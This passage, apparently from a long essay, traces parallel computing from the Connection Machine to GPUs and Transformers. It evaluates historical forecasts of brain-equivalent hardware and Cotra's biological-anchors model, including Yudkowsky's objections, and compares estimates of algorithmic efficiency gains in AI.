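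These figures assumed enough training examples to fill the machine. The test network learned 64 character images, one for each of its 64 copies. A full Connection Machine would have held 1,024 copies and needed as many examples to use them all, but researchers in the 1980s had little labelled data.

### Why Thinking Machines failed

Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in August 1994. The usual explanation is that government science funding fell after the Cold War. According to *Thinking Machines Corporation* (2019), an online history, DARPA and the Department of Energy cut their purchases in 1991 after critics accused them of favouring the company over its competitors. Export laws also kept its most powerful machines out of foreign markets, and by 1992 it was losing money. In *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (1995), the journalist Gary Taubes rejected this explanation and blamed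 the company for mishandling a promising new market in which it had a head start.

There was also a technical problem. According to *Connection Machine*, ordinary microprocessors were gaining speed much faster than custom-built ones, so the company used standard chips in its next model, the CM-5. Single processors were then improving about a hundredfold per decade, or fourfold every three years. A special processor that took three years to develop therefore needed at least a fourfold advantage at the start just to match the standard chips available when it was finished. Waltz was right that mass production would make processors cheap, but the largest market by far was for personal computers, and competitors could build parallel machines from the same chips.

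These explanations are compatible. A company with a few government customers could not easily survive both a fall in orders and the loss of its technical advantage. The Los Angeles Times (1994) called the Connection Machine revolutionary technology but a commercial flop, and suggested that its software might be its real legacy. That was a reasonable guess, since graphics processors also run one program on many pieces of data.

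### Graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) calculates the colours of millions of points on a screen, mostly by running the same short program for each point. Video games gave these chips the mass market that the Connection Machine never had. Single processors stopped getting much faster after about 2004, which gave researchers a stronger reason to try GPUs for other work.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used a graphics card with 240 small processors to train deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network that learns from unlabelled data. The card was 12 to 72 times as fast as their conventional processors, and it cut the training time for a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. The earlier networks they surveyed had fewer than 4 million weights.

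The speed-up depended on careful programming. Multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), each with a thousand rows and columns, took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5 percent of that time went to arithmetic and the rest to moving data to and from the card. Raina and colleagues therefore kept the weights on the card throughout training and sent it examples in large batches.

*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) reports that plain back-propagation, an old method, set a new record in reading handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.35 percent. The training used large networks, many distorted copies of the training images, and graphics cards to speed up the learning. Ordinary processors were too slow to train such large networks in practice.

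The result that convinced much of the field came in 2012. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described a network with 60 million weights, later known as AlexNet, that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards. In that year's ImageNet competition, a version of the network failed to include the correct answer in its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

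Hardware was only part of the reason. The network learned from 1.2 million labelled images, while earlier collections typically held tens of thousands. Its neurons used a simpler output formula, which let a smaller test network learn six times as fast, and a new technique called dropout helped prevent it from memorising the training images. But the network's size was limited mainly by the GPUs' memory and by how long the researchers were willing to wait for it to train. They expected faster GPUs and larger datasets alone to improve the results.

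The same year, Google trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 conventional processor cores (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012, *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*). Within a year, another group did the same job with a small number of GPUs.

### Transformers and training clusters

Language was harder to divide up than pictures. The leading language models of the mid-2010s were recurrent networks, which read a text in order and keep a summary of what they have read so far. For each new token, the network calculates

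new summary = f(old summary, new token),

so it cannot finish with the thousandth token until it has dealt with the other 999. A GPU can read many texts at once, but it has to go through each one in sequence.

Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 to remove this restriction. For every position in the text, each layer calculates how relevant each earlier position is and averages their information, weighted by relevance. During training the whole text is known, so the computer can process all the positions at the same time. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a recurrent network needs at least 1,000 sequential steps, while a Transformer with 24 layers needs 24, each made up of a few large matrix multiplications.

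The Transformer compares about half a million pairs of positions in such a text, but it makes these comparisons in parallel, so it can do more arithmetic than a recurrent network and still finish sooner. This time saving is separate from any reduction in training compute. The time saving mostly disappears when the model writes an answer, because each new token depends on the one before it.

A current training cluster has tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, each of them highly parallel. By the earlier estimate for AMD's MI455X, 100,000 of these chips could perform about 840 billion 8-bit operations at every clock step. The Connection Machine, by comparison, had 65,536 one-bit processors.

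Developers spread each copy of a model over many chips, train several copies on different pieces of text and combine the corrections, much as Zhang and colleagues did. Amdahl's law still applies, so if 1 part in 100,000 of the work must be done serially, 100,000 chips run at half the speed they would reach if all of it could be done in parallel. Each added copy also helps less, because once a correction is based on enough text, more text barely improves it.

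### Testing the hardware lottery

Neural networks may have won because they were the best idea, or because a chip made for games happened to suit them. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title as a name for cases where an idea succeeds because it fits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Waltz had made a similar point in 1988, crediting the computer scientist John Backus. Waltz thought AI's long attachment to trial-and-error search came partly from its reliance on serial computers.

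Hooker's main example is the "lost decades" of neural networks. Researchers had back-propagation and most of the other necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until the 2010s. She mainly blames the ordinary processor, which has to move data through a narrow channel to and from memory and handles large matrix multiplications badly. The usual AI languages, Lisp and Prolog, also contributed to the delay because they suited hand-written logical rules and made neural networks awkward to program. She considers the adoption of GPUs for neural networks a fluke.

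The CM-2, a later model of the Connection Machine, had special circuits for arithmetic, and by Zhang and colleagues' figures it ran neural networks more than three times as fast as a Cray. Hooker's history is therefore wrong, or at least incomplete, when it lists the Connection Machine among computers that favoured logic programming and were poorly suited to neural networks. That description may be fair to the first model, whose one-bit processors were slow at multiplication. Witbrock and Zagha (1989), in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, reported training at 900 million connections per second on another machine suited to neural networks, an experimental IBM computer with 566 processors.

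Suitable parallel hardware existed by 1990, but it was too slow and expensive to train a network like AlexNet, which had 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million images. Updating every weight once for each image would take 7.2 × 10^13 updates, or about three weeks at the Connection Machine's 40 million per second. The actual time would be longer, because the network applies many of its weights at hundreds of points in each image. Krizhevsky and colleagues made many passes through the images in less than a week, on two graphics cards that cost a few hundred dollars each. Waltz put the price of a Connection Machine at about $4 million. Even with a better-suited machine, neural networks would still have needed cheaper computing and larger datasets.

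The comparison by Raina and colleagues suggests that a method could run up to about 70 times faster on hardware that suited it than on other hardware of the same period. When single processors were improving a hundredfold per decade, they would have made up that difference in about nine years. At the twofold gain per decade forecast after 2004, they would take about sixty. A poor fit with the available hardware is therefore a much greater disadvantage for a research idea now than it was in the 1980s.

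The word "lottery" also understates how much control researchers have. Krizhevsky and colleagues divided their network to fit on two graphics cards, and the Transformer's designers wanted a model that would train well in parallel. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for future chips, which creates a market for those chips. This is easier for large companies. By Hooker's figures, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers prefer to design for methods that already have customers.

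That could make today's dominant methods hard to displace. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed around Transformers may hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it token by token. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a design for recognising objects from different angles, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on better-suited hardware, and she admits that such questions are hard to answer. Comparing methods by the number of operations they need, as well as by training time, would be a useful test. If a neglected method learns as much as a popular one from the same number of operations but takes ten times as long, the hardware is probably holding it back.

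## Were the dates for brain-equivalent hardware right?

Between 1976 and 2008, several people calculated when brain-equivalent hardware would become affordable, using an estimate of the brain's speed, a budget and a trend in hardware prices. Most of their dates have now passed.

### Waltz's calculation

Waltz based his 1988 forecast on Schwartz's estimate that the brain performs 10^18 operations per second. The Connection Machine could process 3.6 × 10^12 bits per second, which Waltz considered twenty million times too slow. His budget of $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputer of the day, would buy five Connection Machines, which together would still be four million times too slow.

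DARPA's goal was a thousandfold increase in computing power over ten years. Waltz thought this was achievable because the Connection Machine had reached its speed without exotic materials or extreme miniaturisation, both of which engineers could still use. At that rate, computing power would grow by a factor of a million in two decades, and the remaining factor of four would take about two more years. This gives a date of 2010, whereas Waltz gave 2012.

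He estimated the brain's memory at 4 × 10^16 bytes. Two gigabytes cost about $1 million, so the full amount would have cost $20 trillion, roughly ten times the US national debt. The price had to fall a millionfold to fit his budget. If it fell tenfold every five years, that would take thirty years, so he expected the complete machine around 2017. Disks would be cheap enough well before then.

Waltz warned that "building the hardware may be the easiest part". Researchers would also have to understand how the mind is organised, gather the knowledge it needs, and engineer the software for the whole system. He expected this work to continue well beyond 2017. Even a finished machine might need twenty years to reach adult competence, as people do, and researchers would probably have to run that experiment more than once.

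### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

In 1976 Moravec thought that a million small computers would match a person. He expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years, as processors went into cars and washing machines, and tenfold in the next five, which would cut the price of those computers from about $1 billion to $1 million by about 1986. In 2004 he recalled that the plan would have cost a few billion dollars and required an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected such a programme. He thought a supercomputer could reach the necessary speed in about twenty years if people worked on it as hard as the weapons laboratories worked on theirs.

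Moravec based his later forecasts on the retina. In the 1980s he predicted that a $10,000 computer would perform 10^13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. In 1998 he raised the target to 10^14 instructions per second. He expected the largest supercomputers to pass it within a decade and $1,000 machines to reach it in the 2020s.

He chose $1,000 because he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what any person can do. Grace thought this price was far too low. A computer that lasts three years and does the work of someone paid $50 an hour should be worth about $1 million, and a budget that large brings the predicted date forward by more than a decade.

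In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1992) assumed that the brain has 10^14 connections, each performing 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The Ricoh RN100, a computer built to run neural networks, was about 150 million times slower than the brain. Kurzweil argued that the number of components and the speed of each component both doubled every 18 months, so a neural computer would become four times as powerful every 18 months and a thousand times as powerful in seven and a half years. On this basis, he predicted that a personal computer would match the brain's speed by 2012 and its memory by 2019.

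The factor of four was his mistake, because computers as a whole were doubling in speed about every 18 months, and that rate already included the gains from having more components. At that rate, a factor of 150 million takes about 41 years, which moves the date to 2033. Kurzweil cited a new Ricoh machine that was 12 times as fast as a two-year-old model, but one product is weak evidence for a twenty-year trend.

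### How the forecasts did

The Top500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers. For graphics cards, this table gives the makers' peak speed ratings for 32-bit numbers and the cards' list prices, which are lower than the cost of a complete computer.

| Forecast | Brain estimate assumed | Date and price | What was available | Result |
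|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | About 10^12 instructions per second | 1986, $1 million | Late 1980s: a hundred 1 MIPS workstations at $10,000 each, or 10^8 in total; over 10^12 by 2004 | Up to 18 years late |
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10^12 operations per second | About 2000, supercomputer | ASCI Red, 1997: 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s | Correct |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations per second | 2010, supercomputer | Earth Simulator, 2002: 3.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 8 years too cautious |
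| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations per second | 2020 or 2030, $10,000 | NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, 2017: 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s for $699 | Too cautious |
| Waltz, 1988 | 10^18 operations per second | 2012, $20 million | Titan, 2012: 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s for about $97 million | About 10 years late |
| Waltz, 1988 | 4 × 10^16 bytes | 2017, $20 million | Roughly a tenth of that in memory chips | Late; correct for disks |
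| Kurzweil, 1992 | 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | 2012, personal computer | NVIDIA GTX 680, 2012: 3.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s for $499 | About 6,000 times too slow |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 instructions per second, or about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 2020s, $1,000 | NVIDIA RTX 3080, 2020: 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s for $699 | Correct for graphics cards |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 FLOP/s | 2019 or 2042, $1 million | About 10^16 FLOP/s in 2019, at 16-bit precision | Early date wrong; later date still open |

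The 1976 forecast failed partly because Moravec started from bare processors with some memory, while researchers also had to buy disks, screens and everything else. The 2004 figure in the table comes from Moravec's description of a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech. The cluster cost about $6 million and ran at over 10^13 operations per second, or more than 10^12 per million dollars.

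*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 essay Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote as an imaginary dialogue, credits Moravec's book *Mind Children* with the 2010 date for supercomputers. The essay calls this nearly right and gives 2008 as the true year, but 2008 was when the first supercomputer passed 10^15 FLOP/s. Several had passed 10^13 in the early 2000s.

In June 2022, ten years after Waltz's date, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory became the first supercomputer on the Top500 list to pass 10^18 FLOP/s. It cost about $600 million, thirty times his budget. The record had taken eleven years to rise from 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s and another fourteen to reach 10^18, whereas Waltz had assumed ten years for each thousandfold gain. Some of the later growth came from higher spending, since Roadrunner, the record-holder in 2008, cost about $100 million.

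Waltz's forecast looks more accurate if we count less precise arithmetic, which is reasonable because Schwartz's operations mostly worked on single bytes. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Five hundred of them reach 10^18 and, at roughly $30,000 each, cost $15 million, so Waltz's $20 million machine was available by about 2023. His trend for memory prices was also a little too fast. Prices fell roughly tenfold every six years instead of every five, so after thirty years memory cost about ten times what he had predicted.

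Moravec's 1998 forecast looks much worse if we count only general-purpose processors, which are what he had in mind. An eight-core desktop processor that runs at 5 billion steps per second and completes four instructions per step reaches 1.6 × 10^11 instructions per second, about 1/600 of what he thought was needed. Graphics chips made the forecast come true. His original date turned out to be more accurate than his later estimate. According to Grace, he had become more pessimistic by 2009, when he thought home computers would need another 20 or 30 years.

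### What AI could do when the hardware arrived

If matching the brain takes 10^13 operations per second, as Moravec estimated, brain-equivalent hardware existed in 2002. AI at the time was far below human ability, but AI researchers did not have those machines. Moravec's company was building self-steering vehicles with computers that performed about 10^9 operations per second, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy.

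The cheap machines of 2020 are a fairer test, since researchers everywhere could buy them. That year language models could write fluent paragraphs, and *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) described programs that suggested the next piece of code as "a little bit useful". Six years later, AI agents could often complete enormous programming jobs if the results were easy to check, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Moravec had predicted computers for humanlike robots, which need to do much more than write software, but his date was only a few years early for intellectual work.

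However, nobody could have produced these systems on a $1,000 computer. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of AI forecasts, gives a round figure of about 10^23 FLOP for training the language model GPT-3. At full speed, the $699 graphics card of 2020 would have needed about a century to do that much computation, and the Earth Simulator almost ninety years. Titan could have done it in about two months in 2012 if anyone had known what to train.

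In 1998 Moravec foresaw that training would need much larger computers than running the trained system, but he did not include training in his dates. He imagined factories with supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, which would learn from huge collections of examples and copy the results into many robots. A thousand times his brain estimate is 10^17 operations per second, and a hundred days at that speed comes to nearly 10^24 operations, more than GPT-3's training used.

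Waltz was right that the software would take longer than the hardware, but his three obstacles turned out very differently. Nobody has worked out how the mind is organised, but developers built capable AI anyway. They gathered knowledge mostly from text, whereas Waltz had expected machines to need eyes, ears and other senses first. He hoped learning would replace most of the hand-written software, and it did. The twenty-year upbringing was also unnecessary, because thousands of chips can process the training data at the same time. Developers can then copy the trained model, a possibility Waltz mentioned.

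### Does a correct date support the theory?

Each forecast combined a claim about hardware prices, an estimate of the brain's computing power and an assumption that intelligent machines would follow soon after the hardware. The arrival of a 10^13 FLOP/s computer tests only the claim about prices, because that computer would have appeared in the same year even if matching the brain required 10^16 FLOP/s.

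Fast growth also makes dates a poor test of estimates of the brain's computing power. When computing power grows a thousandfold per decade, an estimate that is a thousand times too low gives a date only ten years too early. Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of 10^13 in 2002 and Schwartz's of 10^18 in 2022. If AI had reached human ability at any time in those twenty years, some estimate would have looked about right.

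Grace pointed out that if computers uneventfully passed the brain's level of computing power, we could rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important. In 2015 she calculated that renting 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, equivalent to Moravec's estimate for the brain, cost about $3 an hour. If Moravec's estimate was right and hardware was nearly all that mattered, machines should already have been replacing workers paid thirty times as much. They weren't, so at least one of these assumptions was wrong. This does not count against the weaker claim that cheaper computing makes AI easier to develop.

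Kurzweil and Waltz both rejected the strong view. Kurzweil wrote that a computer's organisation mattered at least as much as its capacity, and that a neural network would still have to learn. He expected researchers to get much of the design by scanning brains.

### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report tried to correct the most obvious omission in the earlier forecasts, which had left out training. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford it.

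In her main approach, the total is a product:

training compute = F × H × N.

F is the computing the model does per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which is three or four words when reading. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds it takes to determine whether a change made the model better or worse. The horizon is short when the task is guessing the next word and could be very long when the task is learning to run a company. N is the number of horizons needed for training. It grows with the number of weights, P, as K × P^α, and researchers estimate K and α from theory and from experiments on existing models.

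Cotra set F at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she expected engineers' designs to be somewhat less efficient. She estimated that the model would have about 3 × 10^14 weights, based on the ratio of computation to weights in existing networks. If the model had to learn from 10^15 horizons of one second each, training would take 10^31 FLOP. A million-second horizon, about twelve days, would multiply this by a million. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from a second to several years plausible.

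She combined this approach with others that used biology in different ways. Epoch AI lists the median result for each of these "anchors" and the weight she gave it:

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computing as a brain does by age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
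| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that all of these figures were much too low. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, with about as much computing power on average as a tiny worm.

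The lifetime anchor shows why she adjusted some results. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, does 10^24 FLOP in total. Training Google's language model PaLM in 2022 took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but PaLM did not transform the world.

To estimate when these amounts would become affordable, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's output. These assumptions gave about an 8 percent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

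### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky, who has written about human-level AI since the 1990s, thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of available computing but knew almost nothing about the other two. The brain shows how much computing evolution's design uses, but people will build something different.

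Yudkowsky compared predicting AI's arrival from the brain's computing power to predicting it from the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people take the computing comparison seriously only because they know less about computation than about energy.

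He also thought a good design could need far less computing than a brain. A fast serial machine can imitate slow parallel ones, but many slow parts, such as neurons, cannot always do the work of a fast one. Some jobs might therefore take a great deal of computing in a brain but little on a computer.

The energy comparison is unfair in one respect. Running the same program on a more efficient chip reduces the energy it uses but not the number of operations, so the number of operations is more closely tied to the task. But different programs can do the same task with very different numbers of operations. This is Yudkowsky's main point, and it applies to training as well as to running a program.

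Yudkowsky also objected to the assumption that better algorithms reduce the computing needed at a steady rate. If that requirement halved every two to three years, a developer with the methods of 2006 should have been able to match the Go program AlphaGo with only 8 to 16 times as much computing. Yudkowsky found this absurd, because researchers in 2006 barely knew how to train a network with several layers. He also argued that if the known route to AI was going to take thirty years, researchers would look for one that needed less computing.

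### Replies and revisions

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's method was mainly useful for setting a rough upper limit. By the time developers can afford to train a transformative system by a known, wasteful method, somebody will probably have built one by that method or a cheaper one. Cotra had made this argument in her report and explicitly allowed for AI not derived from the methods of 2020. On this reading, her estimate does not depend on brains and computers using computation in the same way.

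An upper limit is valid only if the wasteful method works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, because he expected a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design would probably succeed, given enough computing power and decades of further invention. Later evidence supports Karnofsky's view. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI kept improving as developers scaled up, without the paradigm change that Yudkowsky expected.

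Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagreed about Moravec's record. Yudkowsky treated Moravec's date of about 2010 for human-level AI as a failure that should discredit the method. Karnofsky read the forecast as 2010 to 2020 and found it impressive for a prediction made in 1988, since he himself expected transformative AI around 2060 and Yudkowsky expected it sooner. An error of ten or twenty years is small compared with the common belief that such AI was centuries away. But Karnofsky was judging Moravec by other forecasts, which could also have been wrong.

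Cotra soon moved her own dates earlier. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050, with a median of 2040. AI had progressed faster than she expected, and she now thought training with short horizons might be enough. She had also lowered her bar for transformative AI to include a system that automated most AI research, even if it could not do every kind of scientific work itself, because it could help build systems that could.

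In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development and got a median of 2043. John Crox checked Davidson's assumptions against Epoch AI's data in 2025. As Astral Codex Ten reports, Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and chip prices but expected algorithms to become only about 30 percent more efficient per year, while the measured gain was 200 percent, a tripling. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, assumed slower progress than the study found, and admitted she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

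In total, the two forecasters had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold per year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Going from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10^34 takes about 21 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. With the new figures, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

The choice of anchor mattered much less. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's result barely changes using only the neural network anchor with a horizon of hours to days. Her forecast still assumes a system with 3 × 10^14 weights, about 300 times as many as the trillion-weight models that already do a great deal of intellectual work. If those models can become transformative without growing much larger, Yudkowsky was right that the brain was a poor guide to the size needed, even though the scaling method he doubted produced them.

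## How much of past progress came from each?

Cotra's first forecast predicted too late a date, mainly because she underestimated how fast software was improving. Researchers measure that speed by comparing how much training compute developers needed in different years to reach the same performance. The ratio between these amounts is the compute-efficiency gain.

### A worked example

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is a simple case of software progress because the hardware and the accuracy target both stay fixed. Contestants try to beat the record time for training a small language model to predict text with a set accuracy on a standard machine. The record has fallen from about 45 minutes to under 2, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

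Dividing 45 by 2 gives a gain of at least 22.5. Running the new methods for the full 45 minutes therefore provides as much effective compute as running the old methods for 45 × 22.5 minutes, or about 17 hours. Using four machines instead of one multiplies effective compute by another 4, to 90 times the original amount.

The two factors multiply, so researchers use logarithms to divide the total into shares. The logarithm of 4 is 31 percent of the logarithm of 90, so hardware's share is 31 percent and software's is 69 percent. On this scale, a doubling counts the same whether it comes from hardware or software.

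The speedrun slightly overstates software's contribution, because some of the gain comes from code that uses the chips more fully, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations. Progress has also become expensive. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

Large commercial models are much harder to compare. No company retrains the same model every year, and most keep their training compute secret.

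### Chess

Chess has the longest record. Its rating system puts programs from different decades on one scale, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent. Anyone can also test a new program using only as much computing power as an old computer had.

In 2020, the astrophysicist Michael Hippke tested Stockfish 8, a chess program released in 2016, with different amounts of computing power. Its rating was about 3,400 on modern hardware with tournament time limits, and about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 personal computer. It fell to Kasparov's level, about 2,850, only when Hippke cut its computing power to that of a 486, a common personal computer in 1994.

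Deep Blue needed far more computing power to beat Kasparov. Moravec rated it at 3 million MIPS, while the 486 reached at most 100, since it ran at 100 million steps per second and completed at most one instruction per step. On these figures, Stockfish needed at most 1/30,000 of Deep Blue's computing power, which makes the match an even weaker check on Moravec's brain estimate. The comparison probably exaggerates the gain from software, because Deep Blue's designers relied on special chips that searched very quickly but not very selectively. Hippke estimated that better software was worth a factor of 100 to 1,000, or about ten years of hardware progress.

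These tests run a new program on an old computer. Running an old program on a new computer could divide the credit between hardware and software differently, because programmers design for the machines they have. Stockfish's developers also decide which changes to keep by having volunteers' computers play huge numbers of test games. Some of the software progress in chess therefore depended on cheap hardware, as Moravec would have expected.

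Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covered a wider range of problems: game-playing (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, simulating physics, optimisation problems such as scheduling, logical satisfiability and machine learning. Grace found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, so hardware contributed between half and two-thirds of the total. The data were often noisy, but most fields improved through many small steps. This is some evidence against McCarthy's view that the field was waiting for a few Newtons and Einsteins, although none of the six fields required general intelligence.

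### Image recognition and language, 2012 to 2023

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, applied the method to neural networks in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their target was the accuracy AlexNet reached on ImageNet in 2012. To calculate the training compute each later network needed, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images it processed before matching AlexNet. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet, a gain of about 1.7-fold per year. Doubling chip efficiency every two years would have produced an 11-fold gain over the same period.

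However, between 2012 and 2018 developers also increased the compute used in the largest training runs about 300,000-fold, while Hernandez and Brown measured a 25-fold gain in efficiency. Together these increased effective compute 7.5 million-fold, and training compute accounts for about 80 percent of that increase on a logarithmic scale. In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also studied image recognition and found faster software progress. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, and that algorithms and hardware contributed about equally to progress.

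Language models had no single target with such a long record. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead fitted a formula to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error to its size and training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the error, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and the other letters are constants. To represent software progress, the researchers let each weight and each token count for more every year, so that a model from 2023 behaves like an older one with more weights and data. They then looked for the growth rates that best matched the test results.

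The fitted model implies that the compute needed to reach a given error fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, averaging about 2.5-fold per year. The researchers still attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to growth in compute, because compute had grown by an even larger factor.

### Newer estimates

A benchmark, or standard test, soon becomes useless for measuring progress because the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. If two models take different tests, a third model that takes both can link them, much as common opponents let chess organisers rate players who have never met. The paper then compares how much compute developers needed in different years to reach the same score on that scale. Its main method gave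 a sixfold efficiency gain per year, and two others gave tenfold and twentyfold.

Aaron Scher used a simpler approach in 2025. He chose narrow ranges of scores and tracked the smallest amount of compute that had produced a model in each range. The median result was a 16-fold gain per year, and his best guess was 20-fold. This approach relies on very few models, so a chance comparison can badly distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extending that rate for a year gives a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million.

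Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess for all training, including post-training, was a tenfold gain per year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 50. He also cites a comparison that implies a smaller gain of two- to fivefold per year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a test of general knowledge.

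Another measure of software progress is how fast the price of running a model falls. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and calculated what it cost to run each model through a benchmark. They estimated that, for the cheapest models at each level of performance, this cost fell five- to tenfold per year.

Part of that drop came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and offer to customers, so competition keeps prices close to the cost of computing. After they also adjusted for the fall in hardware prices, a drop of about threefold per year remained. This figure measures the computing needed to run a model, which can fall even when the computing needed to train it does not. For instance, a developer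 might train a small model for much longer to make it cheaper to use.

How quickly prices fall also depends heavily on the level of performance. On a test of difficult science questions, prices fell about 31-fold per year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Meanwhile, the average cost of running the benchmarks stayed level or rose, because newer models were larger and wrote out more reasoning.

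| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Training, image recognition | 1.7 | None given here |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Training, image recognition | 2.5 | None given here |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024 | Pre-training, language | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training, many benchmarks | 6 | 2 to 50 |
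| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Running a model | 3 | None given here |
| Ho, 2026 | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The range for the 2024 study comes from a later calculation with updated data. Scher's and Ho's ranges are personal judgements, while the others are statistical. None of the estimates is precise enough to distinguish a threefold gain per year from a tenfold one, though together they make it unlikely that software made no progress.

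### Whitfill's objection

The statistical studies usually assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that this assumption is false and could bias the results in either direction. Ho called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", because the true rate of software progress could be as low as one-ninth of the estimate in one of his papers.

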